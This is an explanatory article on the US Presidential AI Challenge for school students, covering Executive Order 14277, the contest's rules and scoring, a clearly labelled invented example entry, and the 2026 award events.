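# The Presidential AI Challenge for American school students, 2025 to 2026

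## The contest and the executive order that created it, April to July 2025

The Presidential AI Challenge is a United States government contest in which students from kindergarten to grade 12 (K-12, roughly ages 5 to 18) and their teachers propose or build uses of artificial intelligence (AI) for problems in their communities. A White House task force oversees the contest, and the Department of Energy does much of the practical work. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) publishes the rules and results on its website. Under its eligibility rules, the youngest students enter through a class or group leader, older students form teams of up to four with a supervising adult, and teachers enter in groups of up to three. On 9 June 2026 the first lady, Melania Trump, honored the contest's first national champions, six student teams. More than 20,000 students had taken part, according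 to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America’s Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026).

The June event was an awards ceremony at the end of the contest's first round, which had run for ten months. President Donald Trump ordered the contest in April 2025, and Melania Trump launched it that August, as the White House announced in *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* (2025). A second round followed in the fall of 2026 as the Presidential SI Challenge. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, which also appears in the headline of Giella's *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (2026).

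### Models, chatbots and AI literacy

A *model* is a computer program whose behavior comes from examples, called *training data*, while an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. During training, the program produces an answer for an example, a procedure measures the error, and small changes to the program's internal numbers make the next answer slightly better. After many rounds, the model can handle new cases if they are similar enough to the examples.

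An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of several categories. Carrie Robledo of Star, North Carolina, one of the contest's winning teachers, had second graders train one to identify insects (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows*). It's a good first exercise because the typical failure is easy to understand. If a class photographed all its beetles on leaves and all its ants on pavement, the classifier might learn to tell leaves from pavement and label an ant on a leaf as a beetle.

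A *chatbot* answers messages in conversational language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to produce a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. One of the winning elementary teams designed a chatbot that gives children advice when they describe a bullying situation. This is harder to test than an insect classifier, whose wrong labels can be counted, because there may be no set of correct answers for advising an upset nine-year-old.

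The legal definition of AI is broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, so a program made entirely of handwritten rules can qualify. The contest also reads the term broadly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Official Rules and Permission Forms* list "expert systems", which are typically programs of that kind, among the technologies a team may use.

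*AI literacy* is a disputed term, but a workable summary is knowing what AI is, how it works and fails, and how to use and judge it responsibly. Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, defines it as the ability to understand how AI works, use it productively, and evaluate what it produces. The official federal definition, in the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), ranges from technical knowledge and "durable skills" to "civic awareness and future ready attitudes". John Bailey, who directed the department's technology office under George W. Bush, objected in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* (2026) that those phrases have no settled meaning, though he otherwise found the document thoughtful. His objection matters in practice because a school can test whether a student knows why an AI tool confused an ant with a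 beetle, but not whether the student has a future-ready attitude.

Learning about AI is also different from learning other subjects with it. A child who trains an insect classifier is learning about AI, while one who practices fractions with a chatbot tutor is learning mathematics and may not learn how the tutor works. The Education Department's grant policy lists the two separately, as parts (a) and (b). The Energy Department separated them less clearly on an early contest page, *Challenge Tracks*, with the heading "Do you want to LEARN AI or USE AI?" Success in one is not evidence of success in the other, so good test results for tutoring software do not show that a contest teaches AI literacy.

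### Who controls American schools

A president can't add AI to every American school's curriculum, because states and local school districts hold that power. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Federal Role in Education*, states and communities, along with public and private organizations, set up schools, develop curricula and set graduation requirements. Non-federal sources also provided about 92 percent of the money for elementary and secondary schools in the 2012–2013 school year (an old figure, but it gives the rough proportions).

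When Congress created the U.S. Department of Education, it barred the department's officials from exercising "direction, supervision, or control over the curriculum" of any school or school system unless a law specifically authorizes it, according to the department's account of what its role excludes. Under the same statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *20 USC 3403*, the department's existence "shall not increase the authority of the Federal Government over education".

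The April 2025 order used all four tools available to the federal government: conditional funding, guidance, partnerships and prizes. At least 27 states and Puerto Rico already had AI guidelines for their school districts that month, according to *What Trump’s Draft Executive Order on AI Could Mean for Schools* (Prothero and Langreo, 2025).

### Executive Order 14277

President Trump signed Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, on 23 April 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal departments. The president can use one to steer money that Congress has already provided, but not to appropriate more or to tell a school board what to teach.

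**Purpose and policy (sections 1 to 3).** The opening section gives the reason for the order: young people need opportunities to learn to use and create AI so that the United States "remains a global leader in this technological revolution". It ends with the hope that early lessons and trained teachers will "solidify our Nation's leadership in the AI-driven future". Both "remains" and "solidify" imply that the country already leads. The order does not mention China or any other foreign country. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), states the aim more bluntly, as to "maintain America's global dominance", but it does not mention China either.

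Bailey, by then a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Prothero and Langreo that the administration's concern with China, which had recently announced its own plan for AI in schools, helped explain the order. Two months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that "the United States must win the AI race". It is reasonable to suspect that rivalry with China was a motive, but the order's wording supports something narrower, a wish to stay ahead, and contains no admission that American schools had fallen behind.

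Section 2 of the order makes it federal policy to promote "AI literacy and proficiency" by bringing AI into education where appropriate, training educators, and introducing children to AI early. Section 3 defines AI by reference to a statute. The order does not define AI literacy, and the Education Department defined it a year later.

In section 4 of the order, Trump set up a White House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Education to carry out the policy and coordinate federal work on it. Its chair is Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The other original members were the secretaries of agriculture, labor, energy and education, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF, which funds research), two senior White House policy aides, and the president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. The chair can bring in others.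 The membership list on the White House's *AI education* page also includes an official from the Office of the First Lady, which fits Melania Trump's later role.

Section 5 of the order gave the task force 90 days, until 22 July 2025, to produce plans for a Presidential AI Challenge. The agencies had 12 months after the plan was submitted to hold the contest. Trump specified several age categories, separate geographic regions and a variety of themes. He wanted the contest to highlight achievement by students and educators and to spread AI widely across the country. He left the judging, prizes and form of entry to the planners.

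The Energy Department's Office of Science, which has run the National Science Bowl, a quiz competition for middle and high schools, for 35 years, did most of the planning. According to the department's budget request for fiscal year 2027, *Workforce Development for Teachers and Scientists*, the office led the interagency group that drew up the plan and also launched the contest's website. ORISE, which later took over the public pages, is an Energy Department institute managed by a nonprofit contractor. The planners kept roughly to schedule. The official rules were online by 26 July, within four days of the deadline, and the June 2026 finals fell within the 12 months allowed.

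Section 5 of the order provides no new money and relies on "existing funding vehicles" and help from the private sector. The Energy Department has since asked Congress to raise the Science Bowl line from $3.4 million to $6.1 million in 2027, which it says is for the AI contest and other K-12 activities under the order. The same request would cut the department's largest undergraduate internship program by $4.1 million, or about 270 students. The request does not link the two changes, but both fall within a program whose total budget would shrink by $2 million, so expanding the contest would leave less for the program's other activities.

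**Partnerships and school funding (section 6).** Agencies on the task force must seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and nonprofits to develop online materials that teach K-12 students AI literacy and critical thinking. Once the task force announces the first partnerships, it has 180 days to work toward having the materials ready for classrooms. The education secretary had 90 days to issue guidance on using existing federal grants for AI, for instance in teaching materials, tutoring and career advice. The secretary also had to find ways for existing research programs to help states and districts use AI to raise achievement. The task force had to identify federal AI resources, such as the NSF's research institutes, that could support work with schools. Apart from the online materials, which teach students about AI, the section is mostly about using AI to learn.

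Under section 7 of the order, which covers teacher training, the education secretary had 120 days, until 21 August 2025, to "take steps to prioritize" AI in federal grant competitions for such training. The purposes range from reducing paperwork to preparing teachers of every subject to include AI fundamentals in their lessons. The NSF had to prioritize research on AI in education. The agriculture secretary had a similar task, to be carried out through 4-H, the youth organization, and the Cooperative Extension System, which brings university expertise to local communities, many of them rural.

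Section 8 of the order gave the labor secretary the same 120 days to seek more registered apprenticeships in AI-related occupations and required the secretary to set specific goals for their growth. It also called for encouraging states to spend existing job-training money on AI skills, and for favoring grant applicants who promise to develop AI courses and certificates for high school students. The labor and education secretaries were to encourage schools to consider letting students earn college credit in AI before they graduate.

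Under section 9, everything in the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and nobody can sue the government for failing to carry it out.

The order imposes duties only on federal officials, not on states, districts, teachers, students or companies. Adeel Khan, the founder of MagicSchool, which sells an AI platform for teachers, described it as "not a mandate" in Tech & Learning's *AI In Education Executive Order*, which fits the text. Some of the duties are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as those to *establish plans* for a contest within 90 days and to *issue guidance*. The duties to *seek to increase* apprenticeships and *take steps to prioritize* research are much weaker, because an official can satisfy them by doing very little.

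### From the order to a grant competition

The grant provisions show how long the road to a classroom is. On 22 July 2025, exactly day 90, the U.S. Department of Education sent schools and other grant recipients a letter confirming that they could spend existing federal funds on AI, so long as they kept to the rules of each program. This was permission, with some principles for responsible use attached. The department had also just proposed a "supplemental priority" on AI for its discretionary grants, as Langreo (2025) reported that week. Discretionary grants are the ones for which applicants compete. (Formula grants, by contrast, go out automatically according to rules set in law.)

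More than 300 parties commented on the proposal. The department published the final version on 13 April 2026, almost a year after the order, and it took effect a month later. The priority has no effect until the secretary attaches it to a particular grant competition. The secretary can use it as a condition that every application must meet, as a source of extra points, or as a statement of interest that gives applicants no advantage. A district receives money through the priority only if it applies to such a competition and wins. The department described the costs to applicants as "no or minimal".

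Commenters had asked for much firmer rules, including parental consent before schools use AI tools, disclosure from companies about what they do with student data, and national standards for what suits each age. The department added wording on age-appropriate teaching and ethics but declined to set requirements on consent, data or age, saying states, districts and families are better placed to decide. This is consistent with the division of powers in American schooling, but it means the federal government is urging schools to adopt AI while leaving the safeguards to 50 states and thousands of districts. Bailey warned that the department might regret avoiding the question of parental consent, because opposition to screens and AI in schools was growing.

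### The company pledges

The partnerships described in section 6 began as a "Pledge to America's Youth" in support of the order. On 30 June 2025 the White House (2025) announced that more than 60 organizations had signed it, and K-12 Dive, a trade publication, put the number at 67. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first signers, according to THE Journal's *More than 60 Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support AI Education* (2025). By September the list in the White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) also included Anthropic, 4-H and the Boston Consulting Group.

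Signers of the pledge promised to make resources available to young people and teachers over four years. These could be grants, teaching materials, technology, teacher training, workforce programs "and/or technical expertise and mentorship". The pledge lets signers choose among these and sets no minimum, so a company could keep its promise by giving a school district a million dollars or by sending an engineer to talk to a class.

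Some signers later put figures on their pledges. In the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025), Google commits $1 billion to education and job training in the United States, though the total covers much more than AI lessons for schoolchildren. Many signers also sell AI products, some of them to schools, and a free classroom resource can also serve to introduce a product. Teachers need not refuse the help for that reason, but they might want to check whether a donated lesson explains how AI fails or mainly shows how to use the donor's tool. Axios (2025) saw the pledge as a sign of the administration's embrace of AI companies and contrasted it with the Biden administration's emphasis on safety.

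### How educators received the order in 2025

Education organizations mostly welcomed the order, often with some surprise that it had been issued. Khan could not recall a White House issuing anything like it on technology in K-12 schools. Jeremy Roschelle, who co-directs learning sciences research at Digital Promise, was glad of the national attention and particularly liked the contest. In Roschelle's experience, challenges interest people in a new area while letting them choose what to work on, and they show what students in real districts can do, which people at the national level may underestimate.

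"You can't order people to know something," Roschelle told Tech & Learning, worried that AI literacy would shrink to a slide presentation that teachers sit through and tick off. Pat Yongpradit of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science education, responded to press accounts of a leaked draft. Yongpradit praised its focus on literacy and critical thinking but said literacy should go beyond using AI to managing what it does and designing with it responsibly. Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, an educators' association, wanted more support for school leaders. When South ran the Education Department's technology office under Obama, there was plenty of training for teachers but almost none for school leaders.

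It was unclear who in Washington would do the work. The administration had recently eliminated the Education Department team that helped states and districts with technology, and the department was down to about half the staff it had when Trump took office. A month before signing the AI order, Trump had signed another that called for dismantling the department, and Route Fifty's *Trump unveils sweeping order to bring AI into US education* (2025) noted that it was not yet clear how the two orders would fit together. Bailey found it hard to reconcile a new national priority with a retreat from federal education policy, though he allowed that a leaner department might suit the administration's purposes. He also warned that federal backing could do harm, because good work in education had become controversial in the past after Washington made it a priority. One of his examples was the Common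 Core, a set of shared standards for mathematics and English.

These were nearly all people who run organizations with a stake in educational technology, so their welcome is weak evidence of what teachers and parents thought. The Education Department collected comments on its grant proposal that summer from a wider group, which was much more divided. Many commenters, including families and educators, supported AI literacy as preparation for work. Many others opposed the proposal outright. Some urged the department to keep children away from AI altogether, and several objected that the tools were unstudied and unregulated. Multiple commenters wanted children to master basic academic skills before they used AI. The department published no tally of the two sides. It told opponents that it was not itself giving AI to any student, and that the country had to teach young people to use the technology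 to remain "a global leader", a phrase from the opening of Trump's order.

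## The launch and the rules, August 2025 to January 2026

The contest had a website and rules before most Americans had heard of it. THE Journal, an education publication, reported a launch on 1 August 2025 in *Presidential AI Challenge Seeks Innovative AI Solutions for Learning and Community* (2025). Melania Trump launched the contest again on 26 August, the day registration opened, with a short video for students.

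In the video, she said she had made an "AI-powered audio book" and "championed online safety through the Take It Down ...". Superville (2025) explains both in *Melania Trump wants you to use AI to solve your community issues*. In May, the first lady had announced an audio version of her memoir, *Melania*, read entirely by software in her voice. The Take It Down Act penalizes online sexual exploitation that uses images, whether real or *deepfakes* (convincing fakes generated by AI). She lobbied Congress for it, and when the president signed it that month, he had her sign it too.

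Those two projects probably explain why she, rather than Kratsios or a cabinet secretary, became the contest's public face. When the White House (2025) announced that she would host a September meeting of the AI education task force, it mentioned both projects and Be Best, her initiative to protect children online. She also told the New York Post that she hoped to become the "First Lady of Technology", according to Axios' *Melania Trump unveils new "age of AI" challenge for students and teachers*.

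Reporters picked up the video's comparison with aviation, in which she said America "once led the world into the skies" and was "poised to lead again". The order had not mentioned China, but at the September meeting the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said the United States would lead the world in AI, "not China, not any of our other foreign adversaries", and that the contest would prepare young people to win that race.

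The first lady was emphatic about AI's promise but said little about its risks. In the White House launch statement, she said that within a few years AI would be "the engine driving every business sector across our economy". Making the audiobook had opened her eyes to "countless opportunities and risks", she said in a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Melania Trump Touts Audiobook Experience as She's Handed Top AI Job*. She gave the fullest version of her view in her September speech to the task force, transcribed in Rev's *Task Force on A.I. Education*. She said AI was still at a "primitive stage" and that adults should treat it as they would their own children, "empowering, but with watchful guidance". She named no particular danger in that speech or in the launch statement, although she had worked on one concrete risk, deepfakes.

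She and Kratsios also described the purpose of the contest differently. She called it a first step toward "a base understanding" of AI. Kratsios told Fox News that the aim was to have young people "plugged in and working on and using AI tools". Students can use AI tools without understanding much about AI, so it matters whether the rules reward use or understanding.

### Who could enter

The rules changed several times. The Energy Department posted a set in July. The White House published a guidebook on launch day and revised it on 30 September, and the student scoring changed again on 8 December, six weeks before the deadline. The final version is the White House's *Guidebook for Participation* (2025).

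| Category | Team | Tracks | Cash for national champions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary (kindergarten to grade 5) | A class or group with an adult leader | I, II | $10,000 for the school or group |
| Middle school (grades 6–8) | 1–4 students and a supervising adult | I, II | $10,000 per team member |
| High school (grades 9–12) | 1–4 students and a supervising adult | I, II | $10,000 per team member |
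| Educators | 1–3 teachers | III(a), III(b) | $10,000 per team member |

The supervising adult could be a parent, a teacher or a community leader, and had to be at least 18. This adult registered the team, submitted its project and received all messages from the organizers. Educators had to be full-time classroom teachers in a public or private school, or homeschoolers with documents to prove it. (In July any instructor of K-12 students could have entered.)

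The organizers loosened the rules on AI use for elementary pupils before the launch. The U.S. Department of Energy's July rules limited these pupils to "passive learning" and did not let them use AI tools. By launch day, they could use age-appropriate tools under an adult's direct supervision, provided they followed each tool's terms of service. The change was probably necessary if the children were to do more than watch their teacher.

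A parent or guardian had to sign a consent form and media release for every child before the team could register. According to the official rules on the ORISE website, the consent covered work with volunteer mentors from government, companies and nonprofits and, for elementary children, the use of AI tools. On consent, the contest protected families better than the Education Department's AI grant policy does. Families also agreed not to hold the government or its partners liable for any loss connected with the contest, and gave the government a license to publish the project, though the students kept the intellectual property.

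Anyone who met these conditions could submit a project and receive a presidential certificate of participation. Teams could also choose to compete for prizes. In the middle and high school categories, every student on a competing team and the supervising adult had to be a US citizen, a US national or a lawful permanent resident, so one student on a temporary visa would have made the whole team ineligible to compete. In the elementary category, the requirement applied only to the adult leader.

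### What a team had to submit

Student teams chose between two tracks. In Track I, they wrote a detailed proposal for using AI to address a problem they had observed in their community. In Track II, they built something, such as a phone app, a website or a process. Track III was for teachers, who either taught an AI concept in a new way (IIIa) or created, modified or used an AI tool for their own work (IIIb).

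*Sample Projects*, from the Energy Department's Office of Science, suggests that high school students could forecast demand at a food pantry or plan school bus routes. For elementary students, it suggests an AI tool that decides whose turn it is to stand at the front of the lunch line, which a paper list could do just as well. Deciding when AI is unnecessary is part of AI literacy, but none of the guidebook's questions for students is about whether something simpler would work. Only the teachers in Track III(b) had to use AI for something they could not have done without it.

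Every team submitted a single PDF of no more than ten pages. It had to contain:

- a narrative of at least 500 words, written by the team, that explained the project, what the team had learned, and which tools and sources it had used;
- a link to a poster (Track I), to a video or demonstration of the working solution (Track II), or to a video or demonstration of the teaching method or tool (Track III), with videos limited to four minutes;
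- a signed-off statement that the work was original and credited all AI tools and outside material.

In July the Energy Department had banned teams from using "ChatGPT or other AI tools" to write the narrative. The guidebook replaced the ban with a requirement to cite any tools used in "the preparation of the narrative", which implies that some help from a chatbot was acceptable. The new rule is easier to enforce, since nobody can reliably tell whether a thirteen-year-old had help with 500 words. But the narrative was the judges' main evidence of what the students understood, and allowing chatbots to help write it weakened that evidence.

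Teams could get advice from AI experts and educators in a weekly online session on Monday evenings. ORISE's *Important Dates* lists 16 of these, the last on the evening before the deadline, which was 11:59 p.m. local time on 20 January 2026. (Superville's report of the launch gave the end of December. The official date had been 20 January since July.)

### From state to national champion

Federal staff first checked that each entry was eligible, complete and appropriate. At least three judges then scored it, and the organizers ranked the entries by score within each state, category and track. The top entry in each group became a state champion.

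The seven states with 15 or more members in the House of Representatives (California, Florida, Illinois, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas) had two places for champions in each category and track. Every other state and the District of Columbia had one, and the US territories shared one, for a total of 59 places in each competition. With six competitions for students and two for teachers, there could be up to 472 state champions.

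The second place only slightly offsets the differences in population. California has 52 members of the House and Wyoming has one, so if students in both states entered at the same rate, a Californian team would face about 26 times as many rivals for each place. The organizers evidently cared more about spreading champions across the country than about giving every team the same odds.

State champions went on to one of five regional contests, held online in March and April 2026. Each region had 11 or 12 places in each competition. At this stage, teams presented their projects live and answered judges' questions for the first time. The judges combined a score for the presentation with a score from the written scoring guide, but the guidebook does not give the weight of each. The live questions were an important check, because a student who has relied too heavily on a chatbot or a parent will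 have trouble explaining the project.

Five regions and eight competitions produce 40 regional champions. Under an early version of the rules, the DOE Office of Science's *Competition Tiers*, all of them would go to the finals in Washington. In the final version, the White House decides which of them to invite after the government reviews the students, the adults and the projects. A team could therefore win its region and never compete for the national title. The guidebook sets no criteria for the choice. Some security check is normal for a White House visit, but the guidebook could have separated selection for the finals from admission to the building.

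The prizes rose with each stage:

- **State champions** received a presidential certificate of achievement, *cloud credits* (prepaid use of a technology company's computers over the internet) and other items from companies that support AI education.
- **Regional champions** received the same again and became eligible for the invitation to Washington, a three-day event in June with a showcase at the White House.
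- **National champions** received a presidential award certificate, more cloud credits and the cash.

A team of four teenagers could win a total of $40,000, while an elementary class could win $10,000 for its school. If every winning team were full, the national cash prizes would total $240,000. The official rules make all awards "subject to availability of funding".

### How the judges scored an entry

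Judges gave each student entry up to 100 points. These are the final weights, from the guidebook's December update:

| Criterion | Track I (proposal) | Track II (built solution) |
|---|---|---|
| A real community problem, clearly explained | 10 | 10 |
| Relevance to the president and his administration | 10 | 10 |
| Plan for applying AI (I) or technical implementation (II) | 20 | 20 |
| Research and accuracy of sources | 15 | – |
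| Process and development | 15 | 20 |
| Use of AI and validation | 10 | 20 |
| Originality and creativity | 10 | 10 |
| Quality of the poster (I) or video and other media (II) | 10 | 10 |

The second line, unusual for a school competition, required judges to decide how relevant a project was to "the priorities, values, or vision of the President and his Administration". It was also the first tie-break, ahead of the plan or the technical work. The criterion is missing from what seems to be the earliest scoring guide, in the DOE Office of Science's *Requirements and Deliverables*. It was in the student guides by late July and in the teachers' guides by launch day. In Track I, its ten points were taken equally from those for the community problem and the AI plan. In Track II, they were taken from those for the technical work and the development process.

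Most teams could probably earn these points without thinking about politics. The Energy Department published 20 guiding questions for projects in line with the president's priorities, and most cover uncontroversial goals such as better jobs, safer communities, cheaper healthy meals and less wildfire risk. Several concern children's safety and behavior online, one of the first lady's causes. The exception is the energy question, which lists fossil fuels, advanced nuclear, geothermal and hydropower but not wind or solar. A team planning solar panels for its school roof would have had reason to wonder how its project would score. The criterion may therefore have steered some teams toward safer topics, even if few lost points because of it.

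The December update shifted points toward the poster in Track I and away from the narrative in Track II. In Track I the poster became worth ten points, five taken from the community problem and five from research. Identifying a real problem in one's community had counted for 20 points in the earliest guide and now counted for ten, no more than relevance to the president. In Track II the organizers dropped the separate ten-point score for the narrative and divided its points between development and validation, which gave more weight to building, testing and checking. A team that had planned its autumn around the old weights had six weeks to adjust. ORISE's undated *Scoring Guides* page lists the earlier weights.

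Teachers had a separate scoring guide, with 10 points for presidential relevance and 15 for each of six other criteria, including the accuracy of their AI content and video quality.

### An invented entry

The following team, its app and its scores are made up to illustrate how the Track II guide works. The idea for the app comes from the Energy Department's suggestions for middle schools, which include a tool for identifying poisonous mushrooms from pictures.

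Three eighth graders live in a town where people gather mushrooms in the woods. They train an image classifier on labeled photographs and put it into a phone app. They test the app on 200 new photographs, 50 of poisonous mushrooms and 150 of harmless ones. The app classifies 184 of them correctly, and the team reports an accuracy of 92 percent.

The 16 mistakes make that result worse than it sounds. The app called eight harmless mushrooms poisonous, which means the user misses a meal, but it also called 8 of the 50 poisonous mushrooms harmless. That is about one in six, and any of them could kill somebody.

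Suppose the team notices this and makes the app more cautious, so that it warns the user unless the model is very sure. In a second test of the same size it misses only one poisonous mushroom but raises 35 false alarms. Its accuracy has *fallen* to 82 percent, and it's a much safer app. (A more careful team still might never let the app call a mushroom safe.) A judge might score the two versions like this:

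| Criterion | Maximum | First version | After the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and impact | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Relevance to the president | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Technical implementation | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Process and development | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Use of AI and validation | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Originality | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Video and media | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | **71** | **79** |

The extra testing is worth eight points. Under the August weights the same improvement would have been worth six, so the December change did let careful work earn more points in Track II. The gain depends on the judge, though, because one who looked only at the accuracy figures would think the app had got worse.

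Now suppose a rival team in the same state also scores 79, with a chatbot that explains job advertisements. The judge has tested it and found it less reliable than the mushroom app, but gave it eight points for relevance to the president, against seven for the mushrooms. The rival becomes state champion. (If the two had tied on that line as well, technical implementation would have decided it.)

### Responsible use, privacy and error

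The guidebook has a list of questions for teams to consider as they write their narratives. Three of the questions for students bear on responsible use or error:

- Track I teams should consider whether they have made sure that their proposal is "realistic, effective, and responsible".
- Track II teams should consider how they tested "the accuracy of any AI-generated content, outputs, or predictions (if applicable)", and how accurate they found the results.
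- Track II teams should also consider how the project deepened their understanding of AI and its "appropriate and responsible use".

The question about accuracy is the best of these, because a team can't answer it well without having measured something. Testing also counts toward the score. The 20-point criterion for use of AI and validation covers "testing, accuracy evaluation, or user feedback if applicable", and the 20-point criterion for process also mentions testing. But the "or" means a team could offer a few favorable comments from classmates instead of an error count. Track I teams had nothing to test. The criterion with "accuracy" in its name concerns the research and sources behind a proposal, and the guide doesn't require a team to consider what would happen when its imagined system made a mistake.

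The final guide has no criterion under which judges could mark down a student project for irresponsible use of AI. The July rules included responsible use in two broader criteria. A Track I team had to explain how it would apply AI "responsibly" to earn its 20 points for the plan, and a Track II team had to show a "unique and responsible application of AI" to earn its ten points for originality. The words "responsibly" and "responsible" are missing from the student criteria in the White House guidebook of 26 August and in the final version, though they remain on ORISE's scoring page. It isn't clear whether somebody removed them deliberately or the guidebook's editors worked from an older draft. Only the guide for teachers in Track III(b) kept the word, as part of a 15-point criterion on whether other educators would use the tool "meaningfully and responsibly".

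None of the questions for students cover privacy or bias (the tendency of a model to work worse for some groups of people than for others). The official rules require participants to "respect confidentiality, privacy, and intellectual property rights", with the word "privacy" added after the earliest version. But this is a condition of conduct, listed with the bans on plagiarism and made-up data, and it earns no points. After the finals, experts who spoke to Education Week (2026) doubted that students had fully examined such risks.

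If the mushroom app stored the name of every child who used it and where each photograph was taken, for example, the organizers could disqualify it for breaking the conduct rule, and an alert judge might deduct a few points from the technical score. But nothing in the scoring guide would prompt the judge to check, so the team could keep all 79 points.

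## From submissions to the White House ceremony, January to June 2026

On 16 January 2026, four days before the contest's deadline, Melania Trump spoke to schools across the country by video from the White House to open Zoom Ahead: AI for Tomorrow's Leaders, a live online event for K-12 students. Zoom (2026) had announced the event on 12 January.

Melania Trump spoke about curiosity. She told students that AI could already help them make films, songs, games and clothes at home, and that the skill they needed now was knowing what to ask and how to "think beyond the first answer". She also warned them not to use AI as "a quick solution" and to "never surrender your thinking" to it, according to the text in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Inspires America’s Children to be Curious* (2026). This was better advice than the launch's general talk of opportunities and risks, because students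 can act on it. But it was somewhat at odds with the contest's rules, which by then let teams use a chatbot to help write the account of what they had learned.

She did not mention the contest in her prepared remarks. A class that first heard of it that morning would barely have had time to enter, but a team that had registered in the fall and then stalled might have welcomed a reminder.

The White House put the audience at "thousands of schools". That spring, the first lady told a luncheon for congressional spouses that almost 3,000 schools had joined "the White House AI Workshop", according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Leads Call for Shared Commitment to Transform Lives*. She probably meant the same event. The United States has roughly 130,000 public and private schools, so 3,000 is about one in 40. A school could presumably join with a single class watching, so the figure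 measures the event's reach only roughly and doesn't show what anyone learned.

### State and regional champions

Judges had eight weeks to score the entries. The White House announced the state champions on 16 March, as The Tiger, Clemson University's student newspaper, reported. This was the earliest announcement date in the White House's *Presidential AI Challenge Guidebook for Participation* (2025), and the organizers also kept to the rest of the timetable.

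| Stage | Planned dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State champions announced | 16 March to 1 April | 16 March |
| Regional contests, by video | 27 March to 13 April | The last, East Central, set for 13 April |
| Regional champions announced | 16 April to 1 May | Set for 16 April |
| Finals in Washington | 7 to 10 June | Showcase on 8 June, ceremony on 9 June |

The state champions came from different settings. Two South Carolina high school students who had worked with Preethika Yetukuri, a Clemson mathematics student, won with a proposal but lost at the regional stage. Teams at nine schools for military families also won state titles, according to the Department of War Education Activity (DoWEA, 2026), which runs those schools. The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War. Ohio's champions included students from Heartland Christian. Elijah Stambaugh, speaking for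 the team, told The Business Journal, an Ohio newspaper, that three months before the project the students "had never built anything with AI".

State titles were fairly common, with about one available for every five teams. The Mercer Island Reporter's *Lakeridge students roar with victory at state Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) reported a field of 2,500 teams, and the rules allowed up to 472 state champions. There were fewer competitors per title if some teams wanted only the certificate of participation and did not compete. The number also varied widely between states. A high school team in California may have faced dozens of rivals, while an elementary class in a small state may have faced none.

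The regional contests were harder to win, with 11 or 12 places for state champions for every regional title. ORISE announced in *2026 Regional Winners* (2026) that the regional winners would show their projects in Washington in June. Under the guidebook, the White House was to choose which of them to invite and tell them by 15 May. ORISE did not mention this selection, so the White House may have decided to invite all of them.

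### "Plato" and the March summit

Between the state results and the first regional contest, Melania Trump held a two-day international summit on children, education and technology. It was the first meeting of Fostering the Future Together, a coalition that grew out of her appeal at the United Nations the previous September. The spouses of leaders from 45 countries attended, according to the White House (2026). They spent 24 March at the State Department, in working sessions and at an exhibition by technology companies, and 25 March at the White House.

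On the second day, the first lady walked down a red carpet to the East Room beside Figure 03, a humanoid robot made by the California startup Figure AI (Superville, 2026, *Enter Melania Trump, escorted by humanoid robot*). The robot greeted the guests in 11 languages, thanked them and walked back out.

In her speech the first lady asked the guests to imagine another robot, "a humanoid educator named 'Plato'", which would teach children at home. It could draw on all of literature, science, art, philosophy, mathematics and history. It would always be patient and available, and would adjust its lessons to a child's pace, prior knowledge and "even emotional state". She said children would learn to reason better and have more time for friends and sports.

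Plato was a thought experiment, and no such teacher was present. Figure AI sells Figure 03 as a household helper for jobs such as laundry, cleaning and washing dishes. Nearly everything she described in Plato is software that a child could use on a laptop. She argued for giving the software a body because people have designed the world for people, so humanoids "fit" into it. That is a good argument for a household robot, but it is less clear how a body would help teach a child fractions.

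She called the gains in critical thinking predictable but offered no evidence for them. Such a tutor strengthens a child's reasoning only if it makes the child do the reasoning, which was the point of her own warning in January. A machine that responds to a child's emotional state also has to observe it in the family's home, and somebody has to decide what happens to the recordings. She said that optimism needed to be balanced with caution and that children's safety was "always paramount", but she did not discuss any particular danger.

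The speech was also about national power. She said AI "may reset the modern world order" and that the United States would "secure long-term economic superiority" if American children became the most technologically fluent in the world. She named no rival, but this was an odd message for guests from 45 other countries, whom she had just urged to prepare their own children for the same change.

She didn't mention the contest in this speech either. Both the January message and the Plato speech were about learning *with* AI, and she didn't explain in either one how a model works or why it makes mistakes. A student who wanted to learn *about* AI would have got more from the contest, at least with a good teacher.

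### The ceremony on 9 June

The finalists showed their projects in Washington on Monday 8 June, and the organizers announced the winners the same day. On Tuesday the first lady and Kratsios presented the awards in the East Room. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins were in the audience but did not speak, according to the Washington Examiner's *First lady celebrates AI challenge finalists* (2026). A reception in the Rose Garden followed, according to IANS's *Indian-American students among White House AI challenge winners* (2026).

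The White House named only the six student teams in its announcement. The full list, in ORISE's *2026 National Champions* (2026), also has two winning entries by teachers. Under the contest's rules, the champions were due these cash prizes, along with award certificates and cloud credits:

| National champions | Members | Cash due |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary, Track I: Alcoa Intermediate School, Tennessee | 4 | $10,000 to the school |
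| Elementary, Track II: community group in Aldie, Virginia | 5 | $10,000 to the group |
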